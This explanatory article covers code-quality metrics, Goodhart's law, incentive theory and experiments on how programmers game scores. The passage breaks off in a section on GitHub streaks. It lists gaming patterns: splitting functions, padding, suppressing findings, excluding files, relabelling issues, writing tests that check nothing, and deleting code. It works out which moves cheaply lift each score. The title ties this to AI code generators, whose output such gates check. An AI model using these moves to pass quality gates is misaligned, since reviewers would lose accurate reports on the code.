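# Gaming of code-quality metrics by software teams, and by AI code generators

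## Code-quality metrics and how they become targets

Code-quality metrics are numbers that a program computes from source code or a test run. Software teams use them to estimate things they cannot measure directly, such as how hard the code is to understand, how likely it is to fail, and how much work the next change will take. Programmers have counted lines of code for such purposes since the late 1960s. Later metrics count branches, warnings or tested lines, and a few combine several counts into one score or letter grade.

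A metric value becomes a target when people or programs gain by reaching it or lose by missing it. Some then improve the code, which improves the metric, while others find a way to change only the number. Gaming means improving a metric without improving the quality it stands for, while knowing this or not caring. Human programmers have had decades to do this. Developers now use the same metrics to train AI systems that write code and to check their output.

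### What the simpler metrics count

Lines of code measure size or output, but the count depends on the tool. SonarQube, a widely used code analyser, counts only physical lines that contain something other than white space or a comment, according to SonarSource's current documentation, *Understanding measures and metrics*. Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment, includes blank lines in its count of source lines, according to Microsoft's *Code metrics values*. The same file can therefore have 400 lines in Visual Studio and 300 in SonarQube.

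Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. A tool starts at one and adds one for every point where control can branch, so a function with no branches scores 1 and a function with one "if" and one loop scores 3. Counting rules vary. McCabe treated a compound condition such as "if A and B" as a single decision, whereas SonarQube's Java analyzer adds one for the "if" and another for the "and". Microsoft recommends monitoring the number on the grounds that code with complex control flow needs more tests and is harder to maintain.

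The number of paths through code is a crude guide to readability, since a long, flat list of cases has many paths but is easy to follow. SonarQube therefore also reports cognitive complexity, which SonarSource describes as a rating of how hard the control flow is to understand. SonarSource explains the scoring model in a separate white paper.

A static analyzer reads code without running it and reports likely faults and violations of style rules. Each report is called a finding, and the simplest static-analysis metric is the number of findings. SonarQube grades findings by severity, from "info", which its maker, SonarSource, expects to have no effect on the application, to "blocker", which covers bugs that crash a live system. Every finding also has a status, such as open, accepted or false positive, so a developer can lower the number of open findings by changing either the code or the status.

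Code coverage is the share of code that the tests run. SonarQube calculates line coverage by dividing the number of executable lines that the tests reached by the total number of executable lines. Its overall coverage figure also counts the conditions that the tests exercised. Neither figure depends on whether a test checks anything. A test that calls a function and ignores the result adds as much coverage as one that makes the same call and checks the result.

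### The maintainability index

The maintainability index combines three of these ideas about size and branching into one score, with higher values meaning code that is easier to maintain:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln(LOC)

LOC is the number of lines of code, G is the cyclomatic complexity, and ln is the natural logarithm. V is the Halstead volume, a measure of size that Maurice Halstead proposed in 1977. A tool calculates it by counting all the operators (such as a plus sign) and operands (such as a variable) in the code, then multiplying that total by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different operators and operands. For a whole system, the formula uses each quantity's average per module, which usually means per function.

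A 50-line function with a volume of 1,000 and a cyclomatic complexity of 10 loses 35.9 points for volume, 2.3 for complexity and 63.4 for length, which leaves a score of 69.4.

The raw formula has no lower limit. When Microsoft put the index into Visual Studio, its engineers saw little use in telling one negative score from another, so they set every negative value to zero and stretched the remainder over a range of 0 to 100:

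Rescaled MI = max(0, MI × 100 / 171)

The example function scores 40.6 on this scale. Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) gives the colour bands as red for 0 to 9, yellow for 10 to 19 and green for 20 and above. The engineers chose an 80–20 split to keep the noise down and flag only code that looked very suspicious. The green threshold of 20 equals 34.2 on the original scale, whose inventors put the boundary of poor maintainability at 65 as a rule of thumb. The comparison is loose because the older rule applied to a version of the formula that added points for comments.

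Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister presented the index in 1992, basing it on a narrow set of systems. *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”* (van Deursen, 2014) describes how they derived the formula. They started with Hewlett-Packard systems of 1,000 to 10,000 lines, written in C and Pascal in the late 1980s. Engineers rated the maintainability of each system from 1 to 100. The researchers then computed 40 metrics for each system and used regression to find the combination that best matched the ratings.

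Shape of Code's *Halstead/McCabe* (2025), a blog post on software-engineering data, takes its figures from the inventors' 1994 paper: eight suites of programs averaging 3,568 lines each, or about 28,500 lines in all, and roughly 50 candidate regression models. With so many models and so few systems, one could fit well by chance. Accounts of the sample differ. *Predicting Maintainability for Software* (2018) mentions validation on eleven real systems, while Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser (2007), in *A Practical Model for Measuring Maintainability*, refer to "a large number of systems" without giving a figure. The count of eight at least comes with program sizes, and eleven would still be a tiny sample.

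Today's formula also differs slightly from the one that the regression produced. The inventors and their colleagues first preferred a model that used Halstead's "effort" instead of his volume, along with the number of comments, according to a passage from their 1994 article quoted in Bugayenko's lecture *Maintainability Index*. Welker (2001) explains in *The Software Maintainability Index Revisited* that some academics trusted volume more, and that users later limited the comment term because the score reacted too strongly to it. Toolmakers then copied the coefficients into products for C#, JavaScript and Python without recalibrating them, which is one of van Deursen's seven complaints.

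Another complaint is that every component of the index rises with size, so a line count would be just as useful. Shape of Code tested this on 730,000 methods from 47 Java projects, replacing volume and complexity with estimates based only on line count. The result was within 10% of the true index for 99.7% of the methods, and within 5% for 98.6%. Under this formula, a typical Java method stays in Microsoft's green band up to about 180 lines.

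Heitlager and colleagues, who had used the index for four years as consultants, argue that averaging complexity hides the functions most likely to cause trouble. Most functions in an object-oriented program are trivial, and a few are very complex. Nine functions with a complexity of 1 and one with a complexity of 41 have an average of only 5. The researchers also found that a low score did not show developers what to fix, and that developers dismissed the index because they felt they had no control over it.

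Welker, one of the index's defenders, had applied it for about eight years and considered it an excellent guide to where human reviewers should look, provided that nobody read the score in isolation. The small calibration sample matters little for such a modest use. It matters more once a manager sets a minimum score, because a team that tries in good faith to reach it will mostly write shorter functions.

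### The technical-debt ratio

"Technical debt" is Ward Cunningham's metaphor of 1992 for the later cost of code that a team ships before it is quite right. SonarQube turns the metaphor into minutes. Each of its maintainability rules has an estimated repair time, and the debt is the sum of those times over all findings. SonarSource's *SQALE, the ultimate quality model to assess technical debt*, on the method behind the ratio, gives a simple case: four breaches of a rule with a repair time of 10 minutes make 40 minutes of debt. Nobody times an actual repair. SonarQube then divides the debt by an estimate of what the code cost to write:

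Debt ratio = technical debt / (cost of writing one line × lines of code)

In the documentation for SonarQube Server 2026.5, the default cost of writing one line is 30 minutes. SonarSource's worked example has 122,563 minutes of debt in 63,987 lines of code, which comes to 6.4%. The default grades are:

| Grade | Debt ratio |
|---|---|
| A | up to 5% |
| B | 5% to under 10% |
| C | 10% to under 20% |
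| D | 20% to under 50% |
| E | 50% or more |

The example project therefore gets a B. The formula assumes that a project of 10,000 lines takes 625 eight-hour days to write, and such a project keeps its A until the estimated repair time exceeds about 31 days.

Administrators can change both the development time assumed per line and the grade boundaries, so grades from two organisations are comparable only if both use the same settings. SonarSource's older documentation, *Metric definitions*, gives the time as 0.06 days per line, or 28.8 minutes in an eight-hour day, so the default has hardly changed. Because the ratio's denominator includes lines of code, adding lines lowers the ratio even when no findings are fixed.

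### How a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the remark in Sydney in 1975, about central banks' monetary targets, and recalls it in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) as a humorous throwaway line. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities in 1997.

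In software, the pressure often starts with a dashboard. PSknowHOW's *Tech Debt* documents a project-tracking dashboard that takes the debt figure from SonarQube and assigns a maturity level, from M1 for more than 100 days of debt up to M5 for fewer than 10. It does not divide the debt by the size of the project, so a large, well-maintained system can rank below a small, poorly maintained one. Telescope AI's *Code Maintainability Rating* describes a chart that shows the daily maintainability grade of each part of a project. Both dashboards show these measurements to people who may never read the code, and the maturity levels also show them which direction counts as better. Neither dashboard blocks anyone's work.

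A quality gate is an automatic rule that fails a change whose metrics miss set thresholds. A team can configure its systems so that a failed gate stops the change from joining the main code or halts the automated build. SonarSource's *Understanding quality gates* lists four conditions for SonarQube's default gate. A change must introduce no new issues, and somebody must have reviewed every new "security hotspot", a piece of security-sensitive code. Tests must cover at least 80% of the new code, and no more than 3% of it may be duplicated. SonarQube ignores the duplication condition for changes with fewer than 20 new lines, and the coverage condition for changes with fewer than 20 new lines to cover, because a single line could otherwise decide the result. SonarQube also includes a separate gate for code from AI agents.

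Organisations adapt these thresholds. *Code Quality Gates*, a wiki page from the open-source networking project ONAP, proposes a gold level with more than 80% coverage, less than 3% duplication and an A for maintainability. Its silver level relaxes these to 60%, 6% and a B. SonarSource's *Definition and guide* presents the default gate to auditors as a baseline automated control, which gives a company a reason to keep passing it that has little to do with any particular change.

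*SonarQube Standards and Best Practices*, one organisation's house rules, fails code if any method has a cognitive complexity above 20 or if tests cover less than 70% of the new code. It also cautions against demands such as 95% coverage, because these "can induce junk code". This warning comes from people who administer such rules, but they don't support it with a specific case.

Individual developers have more at stake when a metric affects their pay or appraisal. *You get what you measure*, by the software consultancy Xebia, argues that tying a performance indicator or cash bonus to a coverage value increases the risk that people game it, and that penalizing them for missing the value is worse still. It argues from experience and names no firm that paid such a bonus. Companies seldom publish their appraisal criteria, so evidence about the effects of pay and appraisal is harder to find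 than evidence about gates, whose settings are often public.

Outsourcing contracts can have the same problem. A client could, in principle, make acceptance or payment depend on a maintainability score, which would give the supplier a direct financial interest in the formula. In 1997 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that advises the US military, recommended the maintainability index, though this fell well short of making it a contract term. Its reference guide, which van Deursen quotes, called the index "potentially very useful for operational Department of Defense systems" and advised users to test the coefficients on each major system first.

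### Gaming, sincere effort and justified exceptions

Once a target exists, a score can improve for several reasons other than better code, and the different causes leave similar evidence. Suppose a gate rejects any function with a cognitive complexity above 20, and a developer has a function that scores 24.

When a function exceeds a metric's threshold, a developer might cut it in two at an arbitrary point and pass a dozen variables between the halves, knowing that this makes the code harder to follow. This is splitting, a form of gaming that divides code only to bring each piece under a threshold.

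Another developer might make the same cut out of a sincere but mistaken belief that shorter functions are always better. Management researchers use the term surrogation for the habit of treating a measure as if it were the thing it represents. The tools encourage this habit here. In its guidance on the low-maintainability warning, Microsoft tells developers to redesign the code and try to split it into smaller, more focused pieces. That is often sound advice, but according to Welker, when a team overdoes it, the modules become less coherent and more dependent on one another, and the system becomes harder to maintain even though the index can remain high.

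A third developer might leave the function whole and tell the analyzer not to report it, which is called suppression. If the function is a long but plain list of cases, this may be the best decision for the code. Microsoft's guidance allows developers to suppress the maintainability warning when the code cannot be split or is maintainable despite its size. Microsoft also acknowledges that the rule gives false warnings under certain combinations of software versions. Suppression is justified in such cases because the rule is wrong and forcing the code to comply would make it worse. But a developer who only wants to remove the warning can suppress it with an identical line of code.

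A code repository records each edit but usually not the reason for it. To tell gaming from sincere effort, an observer has to learn what the developer believed, perhaps from a commit message, an interview or an experiment that varies the incentive. To recognise a justified exception, someone has to read the code and judge whether the rule should apply. A raw count of suppressions or very short functions is therefore an upper limit on those forms of gaming, and the true amount may be much lower.

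## What theory and arithmetic predict about gaming

Economists who study incentives assume a worker has certain motives, which a code repository doesn't record, and calculate what that worker would do. Two of their models fit a programmer who has a metric to meet. Neither covers in much detail the easiest ways to change a metric's value, which follow from how the metric is calculated.

### Paying for the part that an employer can measure

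Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employee whose employer can measure only some parts of the job. In one of their examples, standardised tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to neglect the other two. For a programmer, the measurable task might be clearing a static analyzer's findings, and the unmeasurable one designing code that the next programmer can follow.

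In the main version of the model, the personal burden of working depends only on total effort, so more effort on one task makes effort on the other more burdensome. Employees enjoy working up to a point and need extra pay only beyond it. Up to that point, they do not mind how they divide their time between the tasks.

Suppose a job has two tasks, only one of which can be measured, and the work is worthless if the employee ignores the other. On a fixed wage, the employee works as much as they enjoy and divides their time between the tasks as the employer asks. If the employer adds even a small payment for the measurable task, the employee abandons the other task, because time spent on it earns nothing extra. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even if the measure is good and the employee doesn't mind risk.

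The result is milder when the tasks compete less directly. For an employee who does not mind risk, the best payment per unit of measured performance is:

Payment = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from slightly more effort on the measurable and the unmeasurable task. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. C₂₂ is how much extra effort on the unmeasurable task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the best payment is 6. It would be 10 if the tasks did not affect each other, and 14 if each made the other easier to the same degree.

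Programmers fit some of these assumptions better than others. Their hours are limited, and nobody has a complete measure of maintainability, so the basic conflict is real. But work on one task sometimes makes the other easier. A developer who has spent an hour understanding a function to clear a warning can redesign it with less effort than someone who comes to it fresh. The assumption that employees do not care how they divide their time is harder to accept, since many programmers care a good deal about the quality of their code.

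Another difference is that the reward in the model rises steadily with the measure, whereas a quality gate passes or fails a change. A developer gains nothing by going beyond the gate's threshold, so one would expect results to bunch just on the passing side. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) lists this "threshold effect" among the forms of gaming that researchers documented in Soviet production targets.

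A developer who repairs 50 real faults but leaves a poor design alone has still improved the code, so neglecting the unmeasured task is not gaming by itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model does include gaming, because an employee can influence a measure through activities that the employer does not want, such as manipulating accounts. If the manipulation wastes resources, the employer should weaken the reward until this loss balances the gain in genuine work.

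### Austin's model of measurement dysfunction

*Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (Austin, 1996) adds to the model a customer and an employee who wants to please that customer as well as earn money. Austin calls what goes wrong "dysfunction", which *Chapter Two. A Closer Look at Measurement Dysfunction* defines as interference with the spirit, not the letter, of an organisation's stated intentions.

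The outcome depends on how much of the work the manager measures. With no supervision, the manager measures nothing, and the employee does a moderate amount of work. With full supervision, the manager measures and rewards every task that matters to the customer, and the employee works harder in the right proportions. With partial supervision, the manager measures and rewards only some of those tasks, and the employee does more of the measured tasks but takes some of the time from the unmeasured ones.

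Whether partial supervision helps depends on how much the employee cares about the customer. Günther and Grüning (2002), in *On the Selection of Measures to Quantify Organisational Performance*, restate the model with explicit formulas. They multiply the effort on two tasks to get the value to the customer, so complete neglect of either makes the work worthless. The manager sets a target for the measured task and pays nothing to an employee who misses it, much as a quality gate rejects a change. On a scale from 0 to 1, they set the employee's concern for the customer at 0.5. Their formulas then give these results:

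| Target for the measured task | Effort on the unmeasured task | Total effort | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (employee chooses 2.29) | 2.29 | 4.57 | 5.22 |
| 2.67 | 2.00 | 4.67 | 5.33 |
| 3.05 | 1.71 | 4.76 | 5.22 |
| 4.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 5.33 | 0 | 5.33 | 0 |

The manager sees measured effort rise with every increase in the target, and the employee does work harder. But the value to the customer peaks at a target of 2.67, where it is only 2% higher than with no target, and then falls to zero as the target rises further. If the employee does not care about the customer, any target above the starting point reduces this value, which matches Holmstrom and Milgrom's result. If the employee's concern for the customer is at its maximum of 1, the best target raises the value by 12.5%.

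Full supervision would produce far more value. In the same example, an employee with a capacity of 10 units would put five into each task, for a value of 25. Managers who believe their dashboard covers everything important expect a similar gain. Austin argues that they often mistake partial supervision for full supervision, which helps explain why harmful targets persist.

Günther and Grüning read Austin as supporting measurement systems that leave gaps, but Austin is less enthusiastic. *Work in Progress*, a commentary on reporting in software teams, quotes him as writing that partial supervision brings "relatively weak improvements in value" and significantly distorts incentives. The 2% gain in the example fits that description. In the digital edition of the book, Austin, DeMarco and Lister (2013) conclude that software development is "usually poorly suited to measurement-based control".

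Austin assumes that both the manager and the employee know what the customer wants, as *Chapter Eight. Designing Incentive Systems* makes explicit. Code Arcana's *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2018) objects that most companies keep this knowledge among product managers, so engineers may not know which balance to aim for. This objection is weaker for maintainability, because the person who benefits from maintainable code is the next programmer to open the file, often a colleague or the same developer a year later. Developers probably know that person's needs better than their managers do.

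Austin also distinguishes measurement that managers use to motivate people from measurement used only to learn about the work. Employees can seldom rely on this distinction, because a manager can later use the same figures in an appraisal. A developer may therefore start trying to make a dashboard number look good before any reward depends on it.

### The cheapest ways to move each number

In both models, the employee raises the measure mostly by doing real work on the measured task, whereas a developer can often raise a code metric with hardly any work.

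Suppose a function has 60 lines, a Halstead volume of 1,000 and 11 decisions, which give it a cyclomatic complexity of 12. The maintainability index starts at 171 and deducts 35.9 points for volume, 2.8 for complexity and 66.3 for length. That leaves 66.0, or 38.6 on Microsoft's scale of 0 to 100. A developer then splits the function into three, each with 22 lines and a volume of 350. All 11 decisions remain, but every function's complexity starts at one, so the three complexities add up to 14 and average 4.7. A function with that average complexity scores 52.3 on Microsoft's scale.

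Together, the pieces have more lines, volume and complexity than the original. As a single block they would score 37.3, slightly worse than the original. The score improves only because the tool scores each function separately and the formula uses logarithms of size. On Microsoft's scale, cutting a function into equal halves adds about 8.7 points, before small adjustments for complexity and the extra lines. If the developer instead removed all 11 decisions and left the length and volume unchanged, the score would rise by only 1.5 points.

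Microsoft's green band starts at 20, so that threshold gives nobody a reason to split this function. A team rule requiring a score of 50 would, and so would a complexity limit of 10. The split might be a good one if the three pieces do separate jobs, but the score rises by the same amount whether or not they do. *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering*, a newsletter essay, warns that too many functions can obscure how code and data flow through a module, even when each function is easy to read.

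The technical-debt ratio has other weak points. Consider a project of 10,000 lines whose findings would take an estimated 300 hours to repair. At 30 minutes per line, SonarQube puts the cost of writing the code at 5,000 hours, so the ratio is 6% and the grade is B. A team can lower the ratio in several ways:

| What the team does | Debt (hours) | Cost of writing the code (hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
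| Repairs 50 hours of debt | 250 | 5,000 | 5.0% |
| Hides 50 hours of findings | 250 | 5,000 | 5.0% |
| Adds 2,000 lines with no findings | 300 | 6,000 | 5.0% |
| Excludes a 600-line file with 80 hours of debt | 220 | 4,700 | 4.7% |

The boundary between grades A and B is exactly 5%, so a team that wanted to be sure of an A would aim slightly below that.

These options differ greatly in the work they take. If each finding takes 10 minutes to repair, 50 hours of debt is 300 findings. Repairing them would take one person more than a week, while a single configuration entry could hide them all if they came from the same rule. Adding lines by copying or automatically generating them takes almost no work, although SonarQube counts 2,000 lines as 1,000 hours of development. At a target of 5%, every 40 added lines offset an hour of debt.

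The same ratio can get worse when a developer improves the code. If a developer deletes 2,000 redundant lines that contain no findings, the estimated time to write the remaining code falls to 4,000 hours and the ratio rises from 6% to 7.5%.

Coverage is just as easy to raise. Suppose tests run 600 of a change's 1,000 executable lines, and the gate requires 80%. A developer could write proper tests for another 200 lines, or write tests that run those lines and ignore the results. Deleting 250 untested lines, or excluding them from measurement, would also reach 80% (600 of 750). So would adding 1,000 trivial lines and running them all (1,600 of 2,000).

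### Seven patterns of gaming

These moves, together with changes to the status of a finding, make up seven patterns:

| Pattern | What the developer does | Metrics most open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Divides code only to bring each piece under a threshold | Complexity, function length, maintainability index |
| Padding | Adds code, comments or commits only to raise a count or dilute a ratio | Lines of code, commit counts, debt ratio, coverage |
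| Suppression | Tells the analyzer not to report a finding, by a comment, annotation or configuration entry | Number of findings, debt ratio |
| Scope exclusion | Removes files or code from what the tool measures | Coverage, duplication, debt ratio |
| Relabelling | Changes the recorded status or category of an issue so that it no longer counts | Open findings, bug counts, limits on severe issues |
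| Empty compliance | Meets the letter of a rule with content that does nothing | Coverage, rules that require comments |
| Removal | Clears a finding by deleting the useful code that contains it | Number of findings, coverage |

Some of these actions can also be honest, such as when a developer corrects a category that the analyzer chose wrongly. Relabelling becomes gaming when people close bug-tracker entries "spuriously" to lower the number, as the newsletter essay describes.

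Some patterns damage the code, while others only falsify the report. Removal can delete code that users need, such as the handling of a rare error. Bad splitting and padding leave the program working but give the next programmer more to read. Suppression, scope exclusion and relabelling normally leave the program unchanged, and a manager can reverse them by restoring the original settings. Empty compliance also mostly falsifies the report, though somebody has to maintain the useless tests.

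Other workplaces show the same division. *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2008), a blog review of Austin's book, describes a US employment agency in the 1950s that judged its interviewers by the number of placements and the ratio of interviews to placements. Interviewers placed unqualified candidates, which made the service worse. They also destroyed records of interviews that had not led to placements, which improved the recorded ratio.

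Thomas and Uminsky report that official figures for England's health service showed hospitals seeing 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been seen that quickly. Some hospitals had also improved their figures partly by cancelling other patients' scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency department.

A false report can do more harm than a change that degrades the code. Hiding a serious security fault leaves the program no worse, but it removes the warning that might have led someone to repair it. By contrast, splitting a function awkwardly does almost no harm if nobody will open that function again.

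### Why a cheap move may still be rare

The arithmetic shows which moves take little effort, but not how often people make them. Developers also consider whether they will get caught, what their colleagues will think and whether they can accept the result.

Peer review can make suppressing a warning slower than fixing the code. Suppose that an honest repair takes 10 minutes and a suppression comment takes one, but a reviewer who spots an unjustified suppression sends it back, which adds 30 minutes. If reviewers catch half of these comments, suppression takes 16 minutes on average, so the repair is the better choice even for a purely selfish developer. The repair is faster on average whenever reviewers catch more than 30% of unjustified suppressions.

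Reviewers are more likely to catch some kinds of gaming than others. Suppression comments and deleted functions appear in the code change they read. A finding marked as a false positive in the analyzer's interface does not, and an exclusion may be in a settings file that few people check. If review is the main restraint, gaming should shift toward changing the status of findings and the scope of the analysis.

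Another common defence is to use several metrics at once. Thomas and Uminsky recommend this and argue that several metrics are harder to game together. The examples above partly support them, since a developer who pads a project with copied code to lower its debt ratio will raise its duplication figure. But excluding one bad file can improve the debt ratio, coverage and duplication together, so adding metrics offers little protection against scope exclusion.

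Intrinsic motivation, the wish to do good work for its own sake, matters most in Austin's model. In *Performance-based incentives in knowledge work*, Austin and Larkey (2000) conclude that linking pay to measured performance is effective for knowledge workers only if they already have this motivation. Conscientious programmers might therefore use a coverage target as a useful reminder, while programmers who did not care would meet it with tests that check nothing.

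But the target can weaken the motive it depends on. In the passage that *Work in Progress* quotes, Austin warns that, if motivation theorists are right, distorted incentives obscure an employee's inclination to do a job properly out of pride. If so, a target might work well in its first year and badly in its third, with the same developers and formula.

Professional norms are harder to model, because a developer's best choice depends on what others do. Austin models them in a later paper, *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, in which programmers face deadlines they can meet only by taking hidden shortcuts that lower quality. Each programmer can take a shortcut or admit the delay, but admitting it damages their career only if a colleague appears to be on time. Austin concludes that managers can eliminate shortcuts by setting aggressive deadlines, because lateness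 loses its stigma once everyone is often late.

Basten, Müller and colleagues ran the first laboratory tests of this idea (*Impact of time pressure on software quality*, 2021), with software students at a German university. In their version, a developer who admitted a delay lost 4 points if the colleague seemed to be on time, and when one developer took a shortcut, both lost 2 points. If the colleague is honest, the expected loss from honesty is 4 points multiplied by the chance that the colleague's deadline was realistic. Honesty should therefore be the better choice when at least half of all deadlines are impossible.

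One experiment had 48 participants choose between abstract options, with the share of impossible deadlines set at 40%, 60%, 75% or 90%. A second used real programming tasks. Shortcuts became less common when impossible deadlines were frequent enough, as the theory predicted, but the change came at a higher share than the predicted 50%.

The mechanism could also apply to a quality gate. A developer whose colleagues all show passing grades would have more to lose by leaving an honest failure on the dashboard than one whose colleagues regularly report failures. However, the experiment involved deadlines rather than code metrics, and the students were playing for about 18 euros, with no careers at stake.

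## Experiments in which programmers were given a goal or a score

In the 1970s two researchers gave five programming teams the same task but five different objectives. Weinberg and Schulman (1974), in *Goals and Performance in Computer Programming*, then ranked the five programs on all five objectives. Barry Boehm's textbook *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) reproduces the rankings, in which 1 is best and "2=" marks a tie:

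| Objective given to the team | Memory used | Clarity of output | Readability of program | Number of statements | Programming time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least memory | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Clearest output | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2= |
| Most readable program | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewest statements | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2= |
| Least programming time | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Four of the five teams came first on their own objective, and the fifth came second. If the objectives had made no difference, the chance of at least four teams coming first on their own objective would be below 1%, assuming the five rankings were independent.

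Each team did badly at something other than its assigned goal. The fastest team wrote the least readable program, the team that used the least memory took the longest, and the team with the fewest statements produced the least clear output. Austin's model predicts this neglect when a manager rewards only part of a job. The teams improved exactly what the researchers had asked them to improve, so this was not gaming.

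Only one team worked on each objective, so a team's ability could explain some of its ranking. The team that aimed for clear output also wrote the most readable program, ahead of the team that aimed for readability, perhaps because it had better programmers. Ranks also don't show how far apart the programs were, so the "least readable" program may have been only slightly less readable than the one ranked above it.

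Goals affect project managers in a similar way. *The Impact of Goals on Software Project Management* (Abdel-Hamid, Sengupta and Swett, 1999) found that managers given a cost and schedule goal achieved lower cost, while those given a quality and schedule goal achieved higher quality. But such general goals are harder to game than a computed score, because programmers can study the score's formula for loopholes.

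### A score for coding style

In 2015 Prause and Jarke, in *Gamification for Enforcing Coding Conventions*, reported experiments with two teams of postgraduates, who spent just over two months building web applications in Java. Team A had nine members and Team B had eight. The researchers used Checkstyle, a static analyzer that reports breaches of style rules, such as missing documentation comments and bad formatting. Their own software turned its findings into a score for each file:

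File score = 10 − 10 × (findings / non-empty lines)

The lowest possible score was −10. A developer's personal score was an average across files, weighted toward large files and files in which that developer had written more of the code.

If every member of a team scored at least 9, which allows one finding per ten lines, the whole team earned a bonus of a third of a grade on the project. If the team failed, its two highest scorers still got the bonus, so that a few members who refused to take part could not remove everyone else's incentive. Team A competed for the bonus in the first half of the project, while Team B served as the comparison. Team B competed for it in the second half.

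Both teams earned the reward. Team A went from about 0.65 findings per line to none, and Team B from about 0.75 to almost none. Team A's average score barely moved for two weeks, then rose to the maximum in the last few days. In the rush, the team broke features just before it had to present the software. The researchers had explicitly advised Team B to fix problems gradually, and it improved steadily over two and a half weeks.

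Prause and Jarke blame the broken features on Team A's weak organisation and conclude that the scheme has no undesirable social effects. That conclusion is generous, because one of only two teams damaged its product while trying to raise its score. The rules probably contributed to the damage, since only the final day's score counted towards the reward.

The scoring software ignored changes to white space and recognised moved blocks of code, so developers could not take credit for a colleague's clean code by reformatting or moving it. They could still raise the score by padding a file with lines that had no findings. A file with 100 lines and 20 findings scores 8, and adding 100 such lines raises it to 9.

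Prause and Jarke report no padding, suppression or meaningless comments. But they observed the teams only at weekly review meetings and through a questionnaire, so they could easily have missed a few empty comments. The teams also had a legitimate shortcut, because most programming environments can correct formatting automatically.

The score rose, but it is less clear whether the code became easier to read. On a five-point scale, Team B rated the improvement in readability 4.3 on average, and Team A rated it 3.1. Some developers complained that Checkstyle flagged trailing spaces but not badly chosen names. The researchers did not ask outsiders to read or change the code.

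Some of the improvement lasted. Team A's score fell by only about 15% after its reward period ended, even though the team went on to write much more code. One member had complained that the rules were driving him mad, and his colleagues had cleaned up his files the day before the deadline. Several weeks later, he said he had come to appreciate the more readable code and was dismayed to see it decline.

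### A contest over technical debt

*The role of awareness and gamification on technical debt management* separated the effect of seeing a score from the effect of competing over it. Crespo González-Carvajal, López-Nozal and colleagues compared three successive years of students, 77 in total, on the same course at the University of Valladolid. The first year checked their code with several plug-ins. The second year also had SonarQube, which analysed a project every time a student uploaded a change. The third year had SonarQube and a contest with a prize. The study was a quasi-experiment because year of enrolment, rather than random assignment, determined which treatment a student received.

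On the individual programming task, students in the SonarQube group had a much lower technical-debt ratio (Cohen's d = 2.41) and far fewer maintainability findings per line (d = 2.04) than the other students. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, and a value of 0.8 already counts as large. The SonarQube group also wrote more tests per line of code.

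SonarQube also produced the measurements for all three groups, so students in the second year could see the results that the researchers would later compare. The first group had used a plug-in that detects fewer kinds of problem. Some of the improvement may therefore come from students learning which patterns SonarQube reports, and another analyzer or a human reader might not find the same difference.

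To enter the contest, a project had to pass all its tests and reach 95% branch coverage, which measures how many outcomes of the code's conditions the tests exercise. It could have no more than 1% duplication and five hours of debt, and no bugs or vulnerabilities that SonarQube could detect. The researchers then ranked the projects by points:

Points = 3 × branch coverage + (300 − debt in minutes) + (100 − duplication)

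Coverage and duplication were measured as percentages, so one percentage point of coverage counted as much as three minutes of estimated repair work. The winner gained one point on a ten-point course grade, the runner-up 0.9, and so on down to 0.1 for tenth place.

These rules blocked some of the easiest forms of gaming. They used minutes of debt instead of the debt ratio, so students gained nothing by padding a program with clean lines. Instructors also read every ranked project's code to check that it had all the required functions, which kept students from clearing findings by deleting those functions. The rules did less to prevent students from writing tests that check nothing.

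The contest did not improve the code by any of the study's measures of debt. The debt ratio hardly changed (d = 0.04), and neither the density of findings nor branch coverage changed significantly. The number of tests per line, which the contest used only to break ties, worsened significantly.

Some participants said that when they ran out of other ideas, they looked for ways to write the same program with lower cyclomatic complexity, hoping this would indirectly improve their ratio of tests to code. They also worked on their documentation comments to get better marks. This is the study's clearest evidence of students trying to improve a metric for its own sake, but simpler control flow and better comments may well have made the code easier to read.

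The lack of improvement is weak evidence against contests. The comparison included only 16 individual projects from each year, and average branch coverage was already above 90% before the contest, which left little room to improve. Students could not see the ranking until the end, and some said they missed the social side of a game.

In a later study with teams of three or four students, rewards based on a game worked better than penalties based on quality gates.

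In the Valladolid data, comments rose from 19% of lines in the second year to 27% in the third, although comments did not count toward the contest score. Crespo González-Carvajal and colleagues attribute the rise to the instructor, who had noticed the low figure and stressed documentation in class.

### The removal of GitHub's streak counters

GitHub is a website where developers store code and work on it together. Until May 2016, every developer's profile showed their current and longest streaks of consecutive days with at least one contribution. A contribution could be a commit (a saved change), a pull request (a proposed change for others to review) or an issue (such as a bug report). GitHub then removed both streak counters without warning. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, treated the removal as a natural experiment and reconstructed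 the daily activity of 433,138 developers.

Long streaks became much rarer. Of the streaks that began on Mondays in the first ten weeks of 2016 and lasted at least 14 days, 4.4% exceeded 100 days, compared with 2.0% for the same weeks of 2017.

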